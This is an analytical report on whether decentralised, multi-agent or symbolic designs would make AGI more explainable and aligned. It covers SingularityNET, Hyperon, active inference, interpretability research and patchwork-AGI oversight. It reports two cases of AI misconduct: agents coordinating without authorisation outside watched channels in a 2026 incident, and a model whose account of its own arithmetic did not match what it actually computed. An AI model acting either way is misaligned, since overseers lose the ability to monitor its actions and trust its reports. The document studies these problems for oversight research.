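# Decentralised AI as a proposed route to explainable and aligned AGI

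## What decentralised AI means and why it is proposed for AGI

Decentralised artificial intelligence is AI that many parties control together, with none of them able to decide alone. With most advanced AI today, one company gathers the data, pays for the computers, trains the model and sets the terms on which others may use it. A number of researchers and companies would like to replace that arrangement with open networks, usually built on a ledger. A ledger is an append-only record, copied across many machines, in which anyone can detect a later change to an entry, and the best-known kind is a blockchain. Some of these researchers and companies also claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be easier to explain, hold to account and align with human values if it ran on such a network instead of inside one developer's closed system.

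### The terms

In this report, AGI means an AI system, or a group of systems, able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Including groups matters for decentralised AI because some writers expect general ability to come from many narrower agents working together, which they call patchwork AGI. An agent is an AI system that pursues tasks by taking actions and can exchange messages with others. Other definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans". In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

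A system can be transparent without being explainable. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan on the advice of a neural network, then publishes the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the training data, and a log of every application with its score. Anyone can rerun the calculation and confirm that her application scored 0.46 where the bank required 0.50. The system is transparent because outsiders can see what it did and how the bank built it. Explainability means that a person can learn why a system reached a particular output, and nobody can tell her why she scored 0.46. The score comes from millions of multiplications, no single one of which corresponds to a reason such as "your repayments already take half your income".

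Conversely, a bank could keep its model secret but send an applicant a letter giving clear reasons for its decision. The applicant would then have an explanation but no way to check whether it is the true one.

Accountability means that people can trace an outcome to a party who must answer for it, and can make that party correct it. When one bank uses one model to score a loan applicant, this is fairly easy even if the score is unexplained, because the applicant can complain to the bank. If one firm supplied the model, another supplied the income data and a network of strangers ran the computation, the applicant may not know whom to complain to, even if every step was logged.

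Alignment means that a system's aims and behaviour fit what people value, but the definition has to specify which people. In bank lending, applicants want credit on fair terms, depositors want their money back, and shareholders want a profit, so a model can suit any one of these groups and fail the others.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who runs SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network for AI services, is probably the most prominent advocate of decentralised AGI. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he says he would rather not use the word "alignment". He distinguishes a "warm" sense, in which a system shares our goals, from a "cold" sense, in which it never does something horrible to people, whatever its goals. He argues that avoiding catastrophe requires only cold alignment. The promise that a network will carry the values of its many participants concerns warm alignment, and evidence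 of cold alignment does little to support it.

### Four things that people call decentralised

Kersic and Turkanovic (2024), in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, trace some of the confusion over the word "decentralised" to its history. Distributed AI, a field that began in the 1970s, was often called "decentralised AI" in its early literature. Researchers later dropped the label, and blockchain developers adopted it for networks that have no central governance. The label now covers at least four arrangements, each of which can exist without the others.

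A system is distributed if it runs on many machines, whoever owns or controls them. Engineers split a large neural network, or the data for training it, across devices that work in parallel. As Kersic and Turkanovic note, a single entity typically owns those devices and coordinates the work. A company that trains one secret model across three of its own data centres has distributed only the computation.

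**Many agents.** The bank could use one agent to read payslips, another to look for fraud and a third to make the decision, yet run them all on one server of its own and keep their weights private. Kersic and Turkanovic observe that one organisation often designs and controls an entire multi-agent system, even when the agents act without human direction.

In the strict sense, decentralised AI means that many parties own and govern a system. It does not require many machines or agents. For example, twelve credit unions could jointly own a scoring model and change it only when eight of them vote to do so, while keeping it on one rented server and its weights secret.

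One form of decentralisation is to publish a model's weights, usually called open weights. Stability AI did this with its image generator Stable Diffusion, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. A copy works on a single personal computer, with no other agents and no vote. Each user can make a fork, a separate copy that they control, but no one governs all the copies together. Goertzel wants to avoid both closed corporate laboratories and a swarm of unreadable open-weight models. He objects to the open-weight models because a lone bad actor can download one and train away its safety conditioning.

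Real systems mix these features. In federated learning, hospitals or phones train a shared model on data that never leaves them, and a central server combines the results. Many parties own the data and the machines, but whoever runs the server still controls the training. A program on a blockchain can coordinate the training instead, and Kersic and Turkanovic reserve the term "decentralised federated learning" for versions that replace the server this way.

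"Democratised" is also ambiguous, since companies often use it to mean only that many people can use a product, not that those people have a say in decisions about it. *Democratising AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites Microsoft's stated ambition to make AI "accessible to all".

### Who proposes it, and who earns from it

Montes and Goertzel (2019) made an early academic case for decentralised AI, mostly about markets, in *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*. They objected that an oligopoly of very large companies dominated AI and served its own stakeholders. They argued that businesses without much capital needed AI services they could not build, while independent developers who could build them lacked visibility and income. They added that different AI programs could not easily work together because they lacked common standards.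 They proposed a market for AI services on a distributed ledger, which they argued would be fairer and would let AIs coordinate and so develop into an AGI that benefits humanity. The article's abstract bases the case on equity and coordination and does not mention explainability.

Their case study was SingularityNET, Goertzel's own project. It had begun selling tokens, tradable digital units whose ownership a ledger records, before it had a working marketplace. According to Verdict AI's *Hanson Robotics*, the initial sale was under way in December 2017, the full market was due by the end of 2018, and every transaction on the network would be paid in tokens. A developer publishes a service, a customer calls it, and an escrow on the blockchain handles the payment. In its second white paper, SingularityNET (2019) set the larger aims of spreading the benefits of AI to everyone, making the technology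 benevolent by human standards, and rewarding participants who behave well.

In March 2024 SingularityNET joined Fetch.ai, which makes AI agents and blockchain infrastructure, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a system for sharing and selling data, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Their announcement, *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), promised a decentralised superintelligence "that benefits humanity and is inclusive", and computing power that no big technology company controls. Much of the rest described a plan to merge the three organisations' tokens into one, called ASI, with a combined value that the partners put at $7.5 billion. CoinDesk's *Three Decentralized Platforms to Merge AI Tokens, Create AI Alliance* (2024) gave a supply of about 2.63 billion tokens and a starting price of $2.82. Holders of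 the old tokens could swap them at a fixed rate with no deadline. Token holders were to vote on the merger, and a council of four men from the three organisations would govern the Alliance.

The Superintelligence Alliance held together for about eighteen months, until Ocean resigned on 9 October 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that Ocean wanted independent control of its token's economics. The alliance's board replied that Ocean appeared to be in breach of contract and had hurt the token's price. It also said that it would suspend the bridge through which holders converted their tokens, and that it was taking advice on whether the community could decide to destroy some 110 million tokens not yet converted. A handful of directors could therefore halt, at least for a time, a swap that the founders had advertised as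 open indefinitely. This is a small example of an organisation that advocates shared control but leaves the power to suspend a service with a few people, though it tells us little about how an AGI network would behave.

The technology is also less developed than its advocates' rhetoric suggests. Goertzel's current proposal relies on ASI:Chain, a blockchain for running AI across machines with no central owner. After Ocean's departure, Forkast, a trade news site, described the chain as still a test network for developers, and Goertzel himself describes it as coming soon.

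*A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, reaches a similar position from a different starting point, which is that valuable data sits in silos. Hospitals hold patient records, research laboratories hold trial results, individuals hold measurements of their own health, and none of them is keen to hand these to a central company. The paper proposes that the owners of data and computers find one another and cooperate without a central coordinator. It names five obstacles: privacy, verifiability (checking that participants did what they claim), incentives, orchestration, and an interface that ordinary people can use. It argues that existing tools fall short. Federated learning still relies on a coordinator, and volunteer computing projects such as Folding@home have no sophisticated way of checking contributions. Open-source software shares code,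 but machine learning also needs data and hardware that owners often cannot give away. The paper's examples come from healthcare, finance, supply chains and transport, and it does not extend the argument to AGI, as Goertzel does.

The advocates have different interests. SingularityNET and Fetch.ai have issued tokens that could rise in value if buyers come to believe in decentralised AGI. Goertzel heads SingularityNET, became chief executive of the Alliance, and recommends an architecture that his own team builds. He openly acknowledges his interest in the outcome. The MIT researchers are promoting a research programme. Closed developers sell access to their models, so they also have a financial interest in arguing against decentralisation. These interests don't determine whether an argument is sound, but they are a good reason to look for tests by people with no financial stake.

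### The argument in five steps

Montes and Goertzel stress ownership, the MIT authors stress cooperation over data, and Goertzel's later essay stresses being able to see what a system is doing. Put in order, the full case for AGI looks like this, where a node is one participant's machine, or group of machines, in a network:

1. Outsiders cannot inspect what closed developers build.
2. Distributing a system across many nodes and agents exposes its parts and the exchanges between them.
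3. With the parts and exchanges in view, people can explain an outcome and find out who is to blame for it.
4. A network with many participants takes in many people's values.
5. So an AGI on such a network would be better aligned than one inside a single firm.

The opening premise combines the complaint that the company lets no one inspect its model with the complaint that people who do inspect it cannot understand what they see. Goertzel is making the second complaint when he calls the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, "pretty much a black box". That complaint applies equally to a transformer whose weights are public, and spreading a model over a thousand nodes does not make it easier to understand. His remedy is separate from decentralisation. It is a design called Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning that people can read. Evidence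 on whether such designs work is therefore relevant to the premise, as is evidence on how much outside inspectors learn when a closed developer gives them access. If they learn a lot, secrecy is a matter of company policy, and a law could change it without a decentralised network.

Step 2 has some merit. When parts of a system belong to different owners, they have to communicate across a boundary, and someone can record what crosses. But the record may not be useful. Nodes that train a model together mostly exchange long lists of numbers. Agents may exchange sentences, but a sentence need not reflect what determined the agent's next action. The decentralised programme also has conflicting aims, because Singh and colleagues put privacy first among their five problems and look to encrypted computation as part of the answer. A hospital that joins on condition that nobody sees its data limits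 what others can inspect. Singh and colleagues call combining anonymity with the ability to audit an open research challenge. The relevant findings here concern what records of agents' messages reveal, what a ledger or a cryptographic proof can establish about a computation, and what anyone can check when many owners train one model.

The MIT paper also raises a problem for the next step in the argument. Singh and colleagues favour decentralisation, but they say explicitly that it does not address interpretability and that, without a central authority, it is less clear where the fault lies when something goes wrong. If five nodes with five different owners had contributed to the score in the refused loan example, a perfect log would show which node sent what and when, but not which contribution was decisive or which owner has to correct the decision. Tests in which investigators try to find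 the agent responsible for a known failure would show how often a log is enough. This step looks like the weakest in the argument because it relies on transparency to provide both explainability and accountability, and publishing the loan model provided neither.

Step 4 could be true even if the first three are false. Goertzel writes that a network's objective is "by construction, some blend of its participants", and so closer to the general welfare than a company's profit or a state's power. But the system also affects people who don't participate in it. The woman who wanted a loan, for example, may own no tokens and run no node. Participants also have unequal influence, because in many networks voting power depends on stake, the assets that a participant deposits and loses if it is found to have broken a rule. Goertzel concedes that large holders can capture such a vote, and hopes to counter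 this with votes weighted by reputation and constitutional limits on what the collective may do. Relevant evidence includes records of who votes in existing networks and experiments in collecting values from a wider public and building them into a model.

Even if all four premises held, the conclusion would also require that people who can see a fault have the power to correct it, and that nobody can take a copy and run it for other ends. Goertzel spends much of his essay on the danger of a stolen copy. He argues that the copy would lack the living network that made the original capable, but he grants that a determined state might rebuild enough of that advantage, and that in a field like engineered biology an attacker may need only one narrow edge. He also does not expect good values to appear by themselves. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*,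 he said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would probably become compassionate even from a nasty start, and had not quite managed it. Research on rules and penalties for populations of agents, on preventing copies, and on shutting down a shared system therefore bears directly on the conclusion.

Goertzel claims that a readable, collectively governed network is a better bet than an opaque company or scattered open-weight models, though he denies that decentralisation is automatically safe. A flaw in such a network refutes his comparison only if a closed laboratory, with or without proper inspection, would do better on the same point.

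## Symbolic and probabilistic designs whose reasoning can be read

Hyperon, Goertzel's design for a readable AGI, keeps its knowledge in a graph, reasons over the graph with explicit rules of probability, and evolves short programs. Goertzel says that an inspector can follow all of these processes, but that nobody can follow a transformer's in the same way. A second group, around the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the Los Angeles company VERSES, makes a similar claim for active inference, a design in which a system's beliefs are explicit probabilities about named features of the world. If either claim holds, the refused loan applicant could learn the reason for the refusal from such a system, which was not possible from published weights.

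### What an inspector could read in Hyperon

Hyperon is built around the AtomSpace, a graph of nodes and links that holds the system's knowledge. Links in an ordinary graph join nodes in pairs, but a link in the AtomSpace can join any number of nodes and can also point to another link. The graph can therefore hold a statement about a statement, such as "the fraud team doubts that this applicant is a market trader". *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes MeTTa, a programming language for the AtomSpace. Programs written in MeTTa are themselves pieces of the graph.

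An inspector can search the AtomSpace with a pattern that contains a blank. In a toy example from the Hyperon paper, the graph holds the statements that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot, and a query for anything that "is a robot" returns Sophia. A bank's auditor could use the same kind of query to list every statement about one applicant, or every rule that mentions postcodes.

Reading the AtomSpace works well where a person wrote and named the entries. But Hyperon also forms new concepts, by blending old ones or by evolution, and a concept assembled from nine hundred links may match nothing that people have a word for. Some Atoms (the name for both nodes and links) are wrappers around ordinary code or data that MeTTa does not describe. Goertzel and colleagues also expect to use neural networks for sight, hearing and movement, and language models in several places, including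 long-term memory. If a neural network reads a scanned payslip and adds the statement "income irregular", an auditor can find that statement and everything the system later concluded from it, but still cannot see how the network read the payslip. MeTTa programs can also rewrite the AtomSpace, including their own code, so an auditor needs a copy of it as it stood when the system made the decision under review.

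MOSES, Hyperon's evolutionary search, looks for small programs that do a particular job. The user supplies a scoring function, such as one that measures how well a program separates past borrowers who repaid from those who did not. The search runs in many subpopulations, or demes. According to *Info-Evo* (2021), each deme starts from its own "exemplar" program. *A hybrid spatial data mining approach based on fuzzy topological relations* (2017), which applied MOSES to geographical data, describes the rest of the procedure. The software gives the program adjustable settings, or "knobs", mutates it at random and scores the results. At each step it reduces the programs to a standard form, because evolution otherwise tends to produce bloated code. Goertzel's version in *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) adds competition between demes by deleting those that do badly and copying those that do well.

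The search produces a rule such as "refuse if arrears exceed two months and the applicant moved house this year". Anyone who reads code can work out exactly which applicants the rule will refuse, which is much more than they could learn from a neural network's weights. But the rule doesn't show why moving house should matter. People who move may really default more often, or moving could be correlated with something the bank cannot lawfully consider, and the search kept the condition only because it raised the score.

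Hyperon cannot reason about everything at once, so economic attention networks (ECAN) set its priorities. Each Atom has two numbers, for short-term and long-term importance, which the software treats as currencies. Atoms that help with the system's current goals gain importance, and some of it spreads along links to other Atoms. Those above a threshold of short-term importance form the "attentional focus", which serves as working memory. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) adds that ECAN uses Hebbian learning, which strengthens links between items that are active together.

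An inspector can print the list of Atoms in focus at any moment, with their balances. If the applicant's savings never entered the focus, the inspector can see that from the list. Finding out why is harder, because each balance may be the sum of many small transfers.

### One deduction, and then a million

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) come closer than anything else in Hyperon to giving reasons. A PLN statement carries a strength, which is roughly a conditional probability, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence stands behind it. The basic deduction combines a link from A to B with a link from B to C and derives a strength for the link from A to C:

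$$s_{AC} = s_{AB}\,s_{BC} + (1-s_{AB})\,\frac{s_C - s_B\,s_{BC}}{1-s_B}$$

Suppose the woman the bank refused is a market trader. Let A stand for market traders, B for people with irregular incomes, and C for people who miss a payment in the first year. Say that 80% of market traders have irregular incomes (s_AB = 0.8) and 90% of people with irregular incomes miss a payment (s_BC = 0.9). Among all applicants, 30% have irregular incomes (s_B = 0.3) and 40% miss a payment (s_C = 0.4).

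The first product, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, covers traders with irregular incomes. The fraction, (0.4 − 0.27) / 0.7, or about 0.186, is the rate at which people with steady incomes miss payments. The other fifth of traders have steady incomes, so they add 0.2 × 0.186, or about 0.037. The total is about 0.757, so the system would estimate a roughly 76% chance that a market trader misses a payment.

With that explanation, the applicant could dispute the 90%, or show that her own income is steady, in which case the relevant figure is 0.186. She could also challenge the formula, which assumes that once the bank knows whether an applicant's income is irregular, her trade gives no further information about whether she will pay. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain* (2024), which compares PLN with another reasoning system, calls this assumption crude. PLN has an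 alternative deduction formula based on "concept geometry", but the paper describes that formula's assumption as crude too.

The result depends heavily on the assumption. Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 30 are market traders. By the figures above, 24 of the traders have irregular incomes. Among all applicants, 300 have irregular incomes, and 30 of those 300 pay on time. The 24 traders could all be among those 30, and the other six traders could be among the 570 applicants who have steady incomes and pay on time. Every premise would still be true, but no trader would have missed a payment. A critic can find this weakness because the reasoning step is written out, which is an advantage over a neural network that gives only a score of 0.46.

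A useful system would chain a great many such steps. At ten seconds a step, an auditor working eight hours a day would need 347 days to read a million of them. Software can shorten the job by checking the arithmetic of every step and discarding the steps that led nowhere. A search of a million steps may end in a conclusion that rests on only forty, which an auditor can read. If the conclusion does rest on a million, the auditor is in much the same position as someone with a neural network's published weights. She can look at everything, but the reasons are too large to grasp.

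Even the forty steps would not show why the system chose them over others. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel calls this choice, known as inference control, the hardest part of making logic-based AI work at scale. He argues that nobody can write a rule for it, so the system has to learn it from its own history. The system reasons slowly on easy problems, extracts the sequences of steps that worked, and uses them to guide it on harder problems. It repeats this many times in fields such as biology and finance, then merges what it learned in each. Goertzel expects the process to be complex and chaotic.

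The controller matters even more because PLN does not require the AtomSpace to be consistent. Goertzel counts this as a strength, since the system can build a consistent model of one part of the world when it needs one and tolerate contradictions elsewhere. But if the AtomSpace holds evidence both that the trader will pay and that she won't, the answer can depend on which evidence the controller fetches. Suppose that in past cases savings records took a long time to consult and rarely changed the result, so the controller learned to skip them. The printed chain for this applicant would contain no mistake, but it would leave out that her savings would cover two years of repayments.

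To find the omission, the auditor would have to examine the controller as well as the chain. Hyperon could store some of the learned patterns as Atoms, which would make them easier to read than neural weights. But they would still be a large body of statistics about past reasoning, and a pattern that works in both biology and finance may not correspond to any principle a person would recognise. Goertzel also proposes encrypting the most valuable part of the controller to prevent theft, which would hide it from most inspectors too.

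### Active inference

Active inference treats perception and action as forms of statistical inference. Each agent has a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden states of the world and the observations they produce. In the simplest case this is P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s), where s might be the location of a lost object and o the reading of a detector. The agent holds an approximate belief Q(s) about the hidden state, and updates it so as to minimise a quantity that researchers call variational free energy:

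$$F = D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}[\log P(o\mid s)]$$

The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, P(s). The second, accuracy, measures how well the belief predicts the observation. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024) describes minimising F as a version of Occam's razor, because it favours the least complex account that still fits the data.

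Suppose an agent stands at one of ten locations, and the prior probability that an object is at any given location is 0.1. The agent's detector fires 80% of the time if the object is at the agent's own location and 20% of the time if it is elsewhere. The detector then fires. If the agent keeps its prior, complexity is zero but accuracy is poor, and F is 1.47 (in natural logarithms). If the agent becomes certain that the object is at its own location, accuracy is good but complexity raises F to 2.53. F is lowest, at 1.35, when the agent assigns a probability of about 0.31 to its own location, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives.

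In larger models the exact answer usually takes too much computation, so the agent uses the best belief of some simpler form. An inspector who reads Q therefore learns what the agent acted on, which may differ from what its own model and data imply. Planning can also be inspected, because the agent gives each plan one score for how much information it should bring and another for how well the likely outcomes match its preferences. An inspector could use these scores to tell whether the agent went to location seven to look for something or because it already expected to find it there.

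A model with many variables needs a factor graph, which breaks the joint distribution into pieces that multiply together. Friston and colleagues give the example of separate beliefs about what and where an object is, which together pick out one object. The parts of the graph update one another by passing messages, each a list of numbers that summarises one part's belief. The receiving part multiplies those numbers into its own belief and rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one.

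The same scheme can run across several agents. Engineers can cut a very large factor graph into subgraphs and treat each one as an agent. Messages within a subgraph then update that agent's beliefs, and messages between subgraphs are communication between agents. Friston and colleagues illustrate this with an elephant in a dark room. One person who feels around for long enough will find a tail, several legs and a trunk, and work out what is there. Six people who tell one another what they feel will work it out sooner, provided they all have the concepts "tail", "leg" and "trunk".

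Friston and colleagues expect superintelligence to emerge from a network of people and machines that exchange beliefs, not from one enormous model, and they call what emerges "shared intelligence". They call for a common protocol in which every message would carry its probabilities, the shared concept they refer to, and its place of origin. They also claim that such systems would be easier to audit than neural networks, because people could query the generative model and examine its inferences "forensically". They write that biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology, and that the remedy will probably need regulation and social policy as well as engineering. They do not suggest that their design settles who holds power over the network.

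#### When agents share beliefs

Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) at VERSES found a serious fault in the simplest form of belief sharing. In *Belief sharing*, they simulated agents that search a small map for an object and tell one another where they think it is. In one run, two agents began with a slight leaning towards locations 11 and 13 and grew steadily more confident, even though the researchers had restricted their movement so that they could gather no further evidence. In another, four agents began with a strong and mistaken belief that the object was at location 1. All four eventually went there and found nothing, but none could rule the location out because the others' messages outweighed what each had observed.

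The cause is double counting. An agent's belief combines its prior with its evidence, so an agent that sends its whole belief also sends its prior, which the recipient then combines with its own identical prior. If two agents each start at 60% for one of two possible locations, their odds are 1.5 to 1. After one exchange, each multiplies its odds by the other's and gets 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A second exchange raises their confidence to 84% and a third to 96%, although neither agent has made any observations.

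Çatal and colleagues had the agents send only what their latest observation implied, without the prior. This fixed both problems. The researchers then ran every combination of starting points and object locations five times and counted how often the agents found the object. Agents that used the new method were no longer falsely confident, but they found the object only about as often as agents that shared whole beliefs. Both groups did better than agents that did not communicate.

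This is mildly encouraging for explainability. The researchers could watch the beliefs change step by step, write out the update and identify the term that appeared twice. This would be much harder with two language models that had reached a mistaken conclusion by exchanging messages. But the maps were small, every agent was honest, and the researchers had designed the model themselves. The experiment also shows how a readable belief can mislead. An inspector who saw "96% sure" from two agents would naturally take it for strong evidence from two sources, when there was no evidence.

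#### A system that reports on itself

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, propose a system that models its own reasoning as well as the world. Its bottom layer is a generative model that infers the state of the world and chooses actions. The model's factors are explicitly labelled, so a person can read what each contributes. The middle layer uses those inferences as data to model attention, meaning which evidence the system gives weight to. The top layer models the system's awareness of where its attention is. An interface then translates these internal states into ordinary language, possibly using a large language model.

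In the loan example, the bottom layer might conclude that the applicant will probably miss a payment, and the middle layer might conclude that this prediction relied heavily on irregular income and little on savings. The interface would then write a letter explaining both. This addresses the gap in PLN, where a printed chain does not show what the controller excluded. However, the paper presents a design but no experiment of its own. Albarracin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, in which a model of this type reported its emotional states, as evidence that such self-reports are possible.

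One difficulty is that the language model would be a black box between the readable system and the reader, and it could produce a fluent letter that misdescribed the system's states. Because those states are explicit, a tester could catch this by changing the weight on savings and checking whether the letter changed. Another difficulty is that the authors say a user "fluent in the operation of such models" could interpret and audit the system, and a loan applicant is not such a user. Labels are also easy to assign when an engineer builds the model by hand, but if a model learns its own structure from data, someone will need to work out what its factors mean. Interpretability researchers already face this task with neural networks.

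### What the builders have tested

Little published evidence bears on these claims for Hyperon. The 2023 overview by Goertzel and colleagues mostly describes design and plans. It mentions prototypes that controlled simple agents in Minecraft and played Pong, but they acknowledge that comparing today's language models with Hyperon's hoped-for abilities is not fair. As part of their case, they also wrote that language models failed badly at undergraduate physics and economics problems, which is no longer true of the leading models.

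Goertzel is more confident in his two recent essays. He says that his team now has infrastructure that can run Hyperon on networks of powerful machines, that its OmegaClaw agents have a remarkable ability to improve their own code, and that PLN helps those agents reason and helps a product called Rejuve.Bio interpret biological data. He also thinks his team is close to outperforming the big companies' language models in some practical respects. The essays give no task, baseline or score for any of these claims, and Goertzel leads the project he is assessing.

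VERSES has published more that others can check. In *AXIOM* (2025), Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues at the company tested an active inference system on ten simple video games, with 10,000 steps of play in each. It matched or beat two neural systems, DreamerV3 and BBF, with far fewer parameters. AXIOM represents a scene as a set of objects with positions and motions, which is easier to read than the activations of a large network. However, the same team designed the games and ran the comparison, and the scores measure how fast a system learns, not whether a person can follow its reasoning.

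Shared intelligence is much further off. The timetable in *Designing Ecosystems* listed the theory of shared intelligence as established but a working proof of principle as only "aspirational", and allowed eight years for it, compared with one year for the stage the paper equates with AGI in the popular sense. *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals* (2023), a position paper that favours the whole programme, judged that the technology for ecosystems of communicating agents was very demanding and not yet available.

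In the experiment most relevant to explainability, researchers would plant a fault in each of three systems that perform the same task: a Hyperon system, an active inference system and a neural network. They would then give auditors each system's records and measure how often and how quickly the auditors found the fault. Without such a result, the case for readable designs rests on how they work on small examples, where they do look better.

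### How black is the black box?

By 2025, neural networks were already less closed to inspection than advocates of these designs tend to say. Goertzel says that one has to infer a transformer's goals from its behaviour, and Albarracin and colleagues write that the opacity of such models makes outside audits "next to impossible". But in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a trained substitute that breaks the network's activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They then mapped how the features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

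When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found features for Texas active between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as they had predicted. This confirmed that the model used the state as an intermediate step. PLN would give the same kind of explanation: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin.

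The method has serious limits. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute captures only part of the network's activity, so a map can miss steps. A reader also has to decide what each feature stands for, whereas whoever writes a PLN rule knows what it means. A method that works on about a quarter of cases, and only after expert analysis, is not good enough for a bank that must give every refused applicant a reason.

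The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59, and traced two parallel calculations, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it clearly described the school method of carrying the ten, which did not match what they had traced. The language model in Albarracin's interface, which translates another system's beliefs into English, could go wrong in the same way, so someone would have to test its reports against the underlying numbers.

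The difference between these designs and neural networks is smaller than the phrase "black box" implies. Hyperon and active inference are built from readable parts, but may become hard to follow as those parts multiply and the system learns more of its own structure. Researchers can also recover some of the structure of a trained neural network, though this takes considerable effort. Nobody knows which approach would give people better explanations of an AGI, because nobody has built a readable system anywhere near that capable.

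### Where the readability comes from

Goertzel argues that "public, on-chain, inspectable cognition" is easier to observe than what happens in a sealed corporate laboratory. That is probably true, but the argument compares a readable, public design with an unreadable, secret one. Considering a readable design kept secret and an unreadable design made public shows how much readability and openness each contribute.

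PLN's reasoning can be read because of how the system represents its knowledge, and a single company can use the same representation. If a bank ran PLN on one server that it owned, the deduction about market traders would still come out at 0.757, and the bank could print the same chain of steps for the applicant or the regulator. By contrast, the neural network with published weights was open to everyone and still unexplained. Goertzel and colleagues designed Hyperon to run with varying degrees of decentralisation, and PLN's formulas do not depend on who owns the machine.

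Decentralisation could still help outsiders get access to a system's reasoning. A company that runs a readable system can withhold its chains of reasoning, or release only those that make the company look good. An open network that publishes its reasoning as it runs would make this harder, though a disclosure law could too.

It may even be easier to get a full explanation from one owner, because the bank with one server has all its premises in one place. In the architecture Goertzel sketches in his second essay, part of the AtomSpace is public, but each node also privately keeps data, records of its reasoning and judgements about other nodes' reputations. If the deduction about market traders took its 90% figure from a node whose owner will not disclose the records behind it, the applicant can read the step but cannot check the premise.

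## Whether splitting a system into agents makes its work easier to trace

Hyperon and active inference are meant to make the parts of a system readable. Another approach is to monitor what passes between the parts, which themselves stay opaque. If one agent reads a loan applicant's payslips and another scores her, an auditor can compare the first agent's message with the second agent's score, even if both agents are neural networks. The most developed versions of this idea come from Eric Drexler, in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and from a team at Google DeepMind.

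### Services and patchworks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that very capable AI could be a collection of "comprehensive AI services" rather than a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites its own code. In Sotala's (2020) summary, each service performs some task with limited resources and in a limited time. One service might translate documents and another might plan a car's route. The collection becomes general because some services build new ones when a customer wants something that no existing service can do.

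Drexler expects neural networks to remain hard to interpret, but he argues that engineers can still know a good deal about a system from what passes between its parts. A component cannot pass on information it never receives. If a bank withholds applicants' postcodes from the agent that reads payslips, that agent cannot send them to the scoring agent, whatever code the two use to communicate. Drexler acknowledges that a component may still infer some of what was withheld. For example, an employer's name on a payslip may indicate roughly where the applicant lives.

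An auditor can also learn about a system from the services it calls. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using services for synthesising neurotoxins, a monitor could raise a warning without understanding how any of the services worked.

Drexler presents these as measures developers could choose to apply, and doesn't claim that any of them is enough. Well-behaved components may still do unexpected things when combined, and services that can build other services would also make it easier to build the single powerful agent he wants to avoid. His argument doesn't depend on who owns the services, so one company could run them all.

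In the DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists, and common protocols will let those specialists find and hire one another. General ability could emerge without anyone intending it, either slowly or suddenly when someone adds a better orchestrator, an agent that divides up work and assigns it to others. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people might not notice, so they suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across many fields.

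They also tentatively suggest that a patchwork might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers would be "regulating a transparent, external system of interactions" instead of having to align an opaque mind. Elsewhere in the paper, they qualify this claim. They warn of a "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them accountable, and they note that working out which actions led to which results is hard even with one agent.

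Calling a system of agents "transparent" also assumes that they interact only through channels that someone is watching. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents coordinated without authorisation in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep those agents isolated.

### Following one wrong figure

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate a patchwork with a group of agents producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, delegates the search for market news and company filings to agent B. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends, and A combines the results into a summary.

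Suppose a filing gives revenue of $480 million last year and $504 million this year, a rise of 5%. C swaps two digits and passes on $540 million. D then calculates a rise of 12.5%, and A writes that the company had an excellent year, all without a crash. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, and the consequences of an early mistake may show up only many steps later.

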